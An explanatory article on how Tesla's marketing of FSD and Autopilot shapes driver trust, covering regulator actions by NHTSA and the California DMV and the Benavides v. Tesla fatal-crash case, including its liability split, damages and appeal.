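Tesla warns in the manual that the monitoring may fail to alert an inattentive driver. It tells drivers not to use the monitoring to "define or validate" their behaviour, and says the absence of a warning doesn't make it safe or acceptable to stop supervising. Tesla also calls FSD "an early access feature that must be used with extra caution".

Tesla's public posts are much less cautious. *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* (Krisher, 2024) describes an email in which an NHTSA official, Gregory Magno, objected to seven posts or reposts by Tesla's X account. He feared that drivers would see FSD as a "chauffeur or robotaxi" and asked Tesla to revisit its communications.

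In its July 2026 letter about crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA listed 15 public examples, including these:

- Someone who had been on their phone for a long time asked whether they could text and drive with FSD. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".
- In reply to a post saying that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk wrote, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".
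- Musk shared a video of a driver making and drinking an espresso with FSD on. The driver leans the seat back until the wheel is out of reach and says, "I think I can even take a nap".
- Tesla's website says FSD "Drives for You", and a footnote in smaller print adds that the driver must supervise.

NHTSA asks whether each example matches what Tesla designed FSD to do and what FSD has done in practice. It also asks whether the example implies more capability than the system has and whether Tesla plans to revise it, but does not make findings on any of these points.

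Some of the examples are hard to defend. Tesla's manual warns about fog, rain and direct sun. It also prohibits handheld devices, and most US states ban texting while driving. Musk's condition about surrounding traffic doesn't help much, because a driver reading a phone can't judge the traffic.

NHTSA also wants Tesla to list every activity that is acceptable while FSD is on. Publishing that list would help drivers, who currently get conflicting guidance from the manual and the chief executive.

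### How expectations affect a takeover

A driver who expects FSD to cope will wait longer before stepping in. Suppose a car using FSD at 70 mph should start braking gently 245 metres from a queue of stopped traffic, but doesn't. A wary driver brakes at that point, while a more trusting one who gives FSD another four seconds has 120 metres left and must brake twice as hard. If fog hides the queue until the car is 150 metres away, the same four-second wait leaves 25 metres, and the car can't stop in time.

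There is less evidence that marketing creates this trust. Some of it appears in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. But Mary Cummings, an expert for the people suing Tesla, conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users.

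NHTSA concluded that the word "Autopilot" was misleading because it suggests that the driver isn't in control. That seems right in ordinary English, but we can't tell from it how many crashes a different name would prevent.

### The disputes over the name

In November 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a claim that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

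An administrative judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. According to Electrek (2026), the judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days.

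Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and kept both licences, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which the DMV accepted as making clear that a driver must supervise. Somewhat oddly, the car's menus now call Autopilot "Self-Driving", which hardly implies less automation than the old name.

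Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, Lambert reports. Tesla had offered to make the change in September 2026, and in October Germany's transport ministry called "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the system doesn't take over the whole driving task. The new name describes the driver's role much better, but little else on Tesla's German sales page has changed. The page still says the car will drive "almost anywhere" under supervision, and it ends with a section called "The future is autonomous".

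Tesla buyers in the United States have also sued the company over its self-driving promises. Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to stop the buyers from suing as a group, arguing that there is no proof that they all saw the disputed statement, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

### Three kinds of responsibility

After a crash, "who is responsible?" can mean three different things.

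| | Question | Who decides | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and criminal law | Did the driver break the law? | Police, prosecutors and courts | A fine, a driving ban or prison |
| Civil liability | Who must pay for the harm? | A judge or jury, unless the parties settle | Damages, which several parties may share |
| Vehicle safety law | Does the model have a safety defect? | NHTSA, whose decisions courts can review | A recall |

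Under traffic law, a person using a Level 2 system is the driver and must obey every sign and signal. The driver cannot claim as a defence that the car was steering. Some places do let a driver using a Level 3 system look away from the road.

Civil liability can fall on both the driver and the carmaker. The family of the woman killed in Katy, for example, has sued both, while prosecutors have charged only the driver.

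NHTSA looks for defects across a fleet and doesn't have to show that any particular driver was blameless. In its poor-visibility investigation, for example, FSD's warnings could be defective even if a driver should have slowed down in the fog. NHTSA has also asked Tesla to list every form of misuse it considered when developing FSD, and what it did about each. If Tesla doesn't answer the request, it could face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA doesn't award damages, so injured people have to settle or go to court to get compensation.

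### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how these questions can have different answers. It concerned Autopilot in a 2019 Model S, not FSD.

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. The system limited the car to 45 mph on such roads, but he pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 mph. Autopilot kept steering, and a message on the display warned that the cruise control would not brake.

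McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

McGee agreed that he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away if he had been watching. A car travelling at 62 mph takes 11 seconds to cover that distance, which is plenty of time for an attentive driver to react.

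The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it didn't sound an alert or brake. Autopilot switched off with a visual message 1.65 seconds before the crash. Even if the driver had braked hard immediately, the car would have needed slightly more than the remaining 46 metres to stop.

McGee had also received 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned the car. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the final drive, he had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

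The driver knew that he was responsible for the car and that he, not Autopilot, had to respond to stop signs. But he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. These beliefs are compatible, so a warning that mainly tells drivers they are responsible can leave them unaware of which crashes the car will fail to prevent.

### How the driver and the design can both be at fault

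Tesla argued before the trial that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Judge Beth Bloom left that question to a jury in June 2025, because under Florida law an injury can have several causes if each contributed substantially.

Suppose a driver looks at a phone for six seconds while approaching a stopped car. If an alert sounds after three seconds, the driver looks up and brakes in time. If the system waits ten seconds to sound an alert, the car crashes. The driver is careless in both cases, but the earlier alert prevents the crash. To hold the carmaker liable, a jury would also have to find that the longer wait was a defect.

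Florida courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. A jury must judge the design by the technology available when the company made the product.

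McGee's victims alleged three design defects:

- Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads like Card Sound Road, although its manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads.
- The car monitored the driver too weakly.
- The car didn't brake for obstacles it had detected.

They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The messages in the car told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom considered these closer to instructions than warnings, because they didn't mention the risk of injury or death. The manual did mention it, but McGee hadn't read it, and Cummings said the electronic version was hard to access. The jury would also have to decide whether that was Tesla's fault.

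Bloom dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented the system, because in Florida only people who relied on a false statement can sue on that basis. The victims hadn't relied on anything Tesla said about Autopilot. Under this rule, people endangered by misleading marketing they never saw can't bring this kind of claim.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Fortune (2025) reported that the victims had sued McGee separately and settled with him. Tesla's share of the compensation, plus punitive damages, came to about $243 million.

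| | Total damages | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| All damages | About $329 million | $242.6 million |

The total for the estate is based on Tesla's 33% share. The jury imposed the punitive damages on Tesla alone, and they make up more than four-fifths of what it owes.

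Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

On 9 July 2026 several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Failing that, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million and the whole award to about $170 million. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a ruling.

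Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing Tesla when the jury put most of the blame on the driver. That objection isn't decisive, because a company can cause the smaller part of the harm and still behave badly enough to deserve punishment. Tesla (2025) makes a better argument in its motion against the verdict, pointing out that a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages earlier that year in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, on what Tesla calls a materially identical record.

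Tesla also says the trial was unfair because the jury heard about Musk's predictions, other crashes and the company's handling of the crash data. Bloom had already rejected the accusation that Tesla withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith.

### Must a carmaker design for careless drivers?

Tesla argues that a driver who has been warned and has accepted the task is responsible for failing to do it. It points out that people dropped phones and ran stop signs long before Autopilot, and argues that "no other car in existence would have stopped" while McGee was pressing the accelerator.

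The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that carmakers may abandon useful safety features if one reckless driver can cost them $243 million. It also warns that braking for hazards outside the lane would cause more false alarms, raising the risk of rear-end collisions.

The opposing position is that carmakers must guard against carelessness they can foresee, especially if their product encourages it. NHTSA found that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla didn't need to predict McGee's carelessness, because its system had already recorded 23 strikeouts. The victims' other expert, Alan Moore, said Tesla could have locked McGee out for a week after three forced disengagements. Tesla introduced a one-week suspension in the 2023 recall.

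The victims have the stronger argument on monitoring, though Tesla has the better case on braking. Tesla had three other 2019 cars tested and says none could have avoided the crash. Those tests examined collision warnings and emergency braking, so they provide little evidence about whether a lockout would have kept McGee from using Autopilot that night. The victims' experts also testified that General Motors already limited Super Cruise to suitable roads.

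Causation is harder to prove. Both experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. Cummings thought the later suspension rule would "probably" have prevented the crash, which is plausible.

Tesla's argument that it warned the driver is also weaker when the victim is someone else. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was the first of the Autopilot trials with a third-party victim. Unlike McGee, who agreed to supervise the car, the two people beside the Tahoe had agreed to nothing. Making McGee pay is fair, but it doesn't settle whether Tesla should pay too.

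A case about FSD would differ because FSD is meant to stop at stop signs, its cabin camera might detect a driver reaching for a phone, and Tesla allows it on almost any road. The victims' complaint about unsuitable roads would therefore need a different basis, such as evidence that Tesla knew FSD had repeatedly failed at a particular junction.

Marketing could matter more for FSD than for Autopilot, because Tesla makes stronger claims about FSD. In July 2026, Tesla posted a video of a 93-year-old woman using FSD to visit her family and run errands. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that Tesla could face liability if such marketing makes older drivers trust the system too much, and cited the Miami verdict as a possible precedent.
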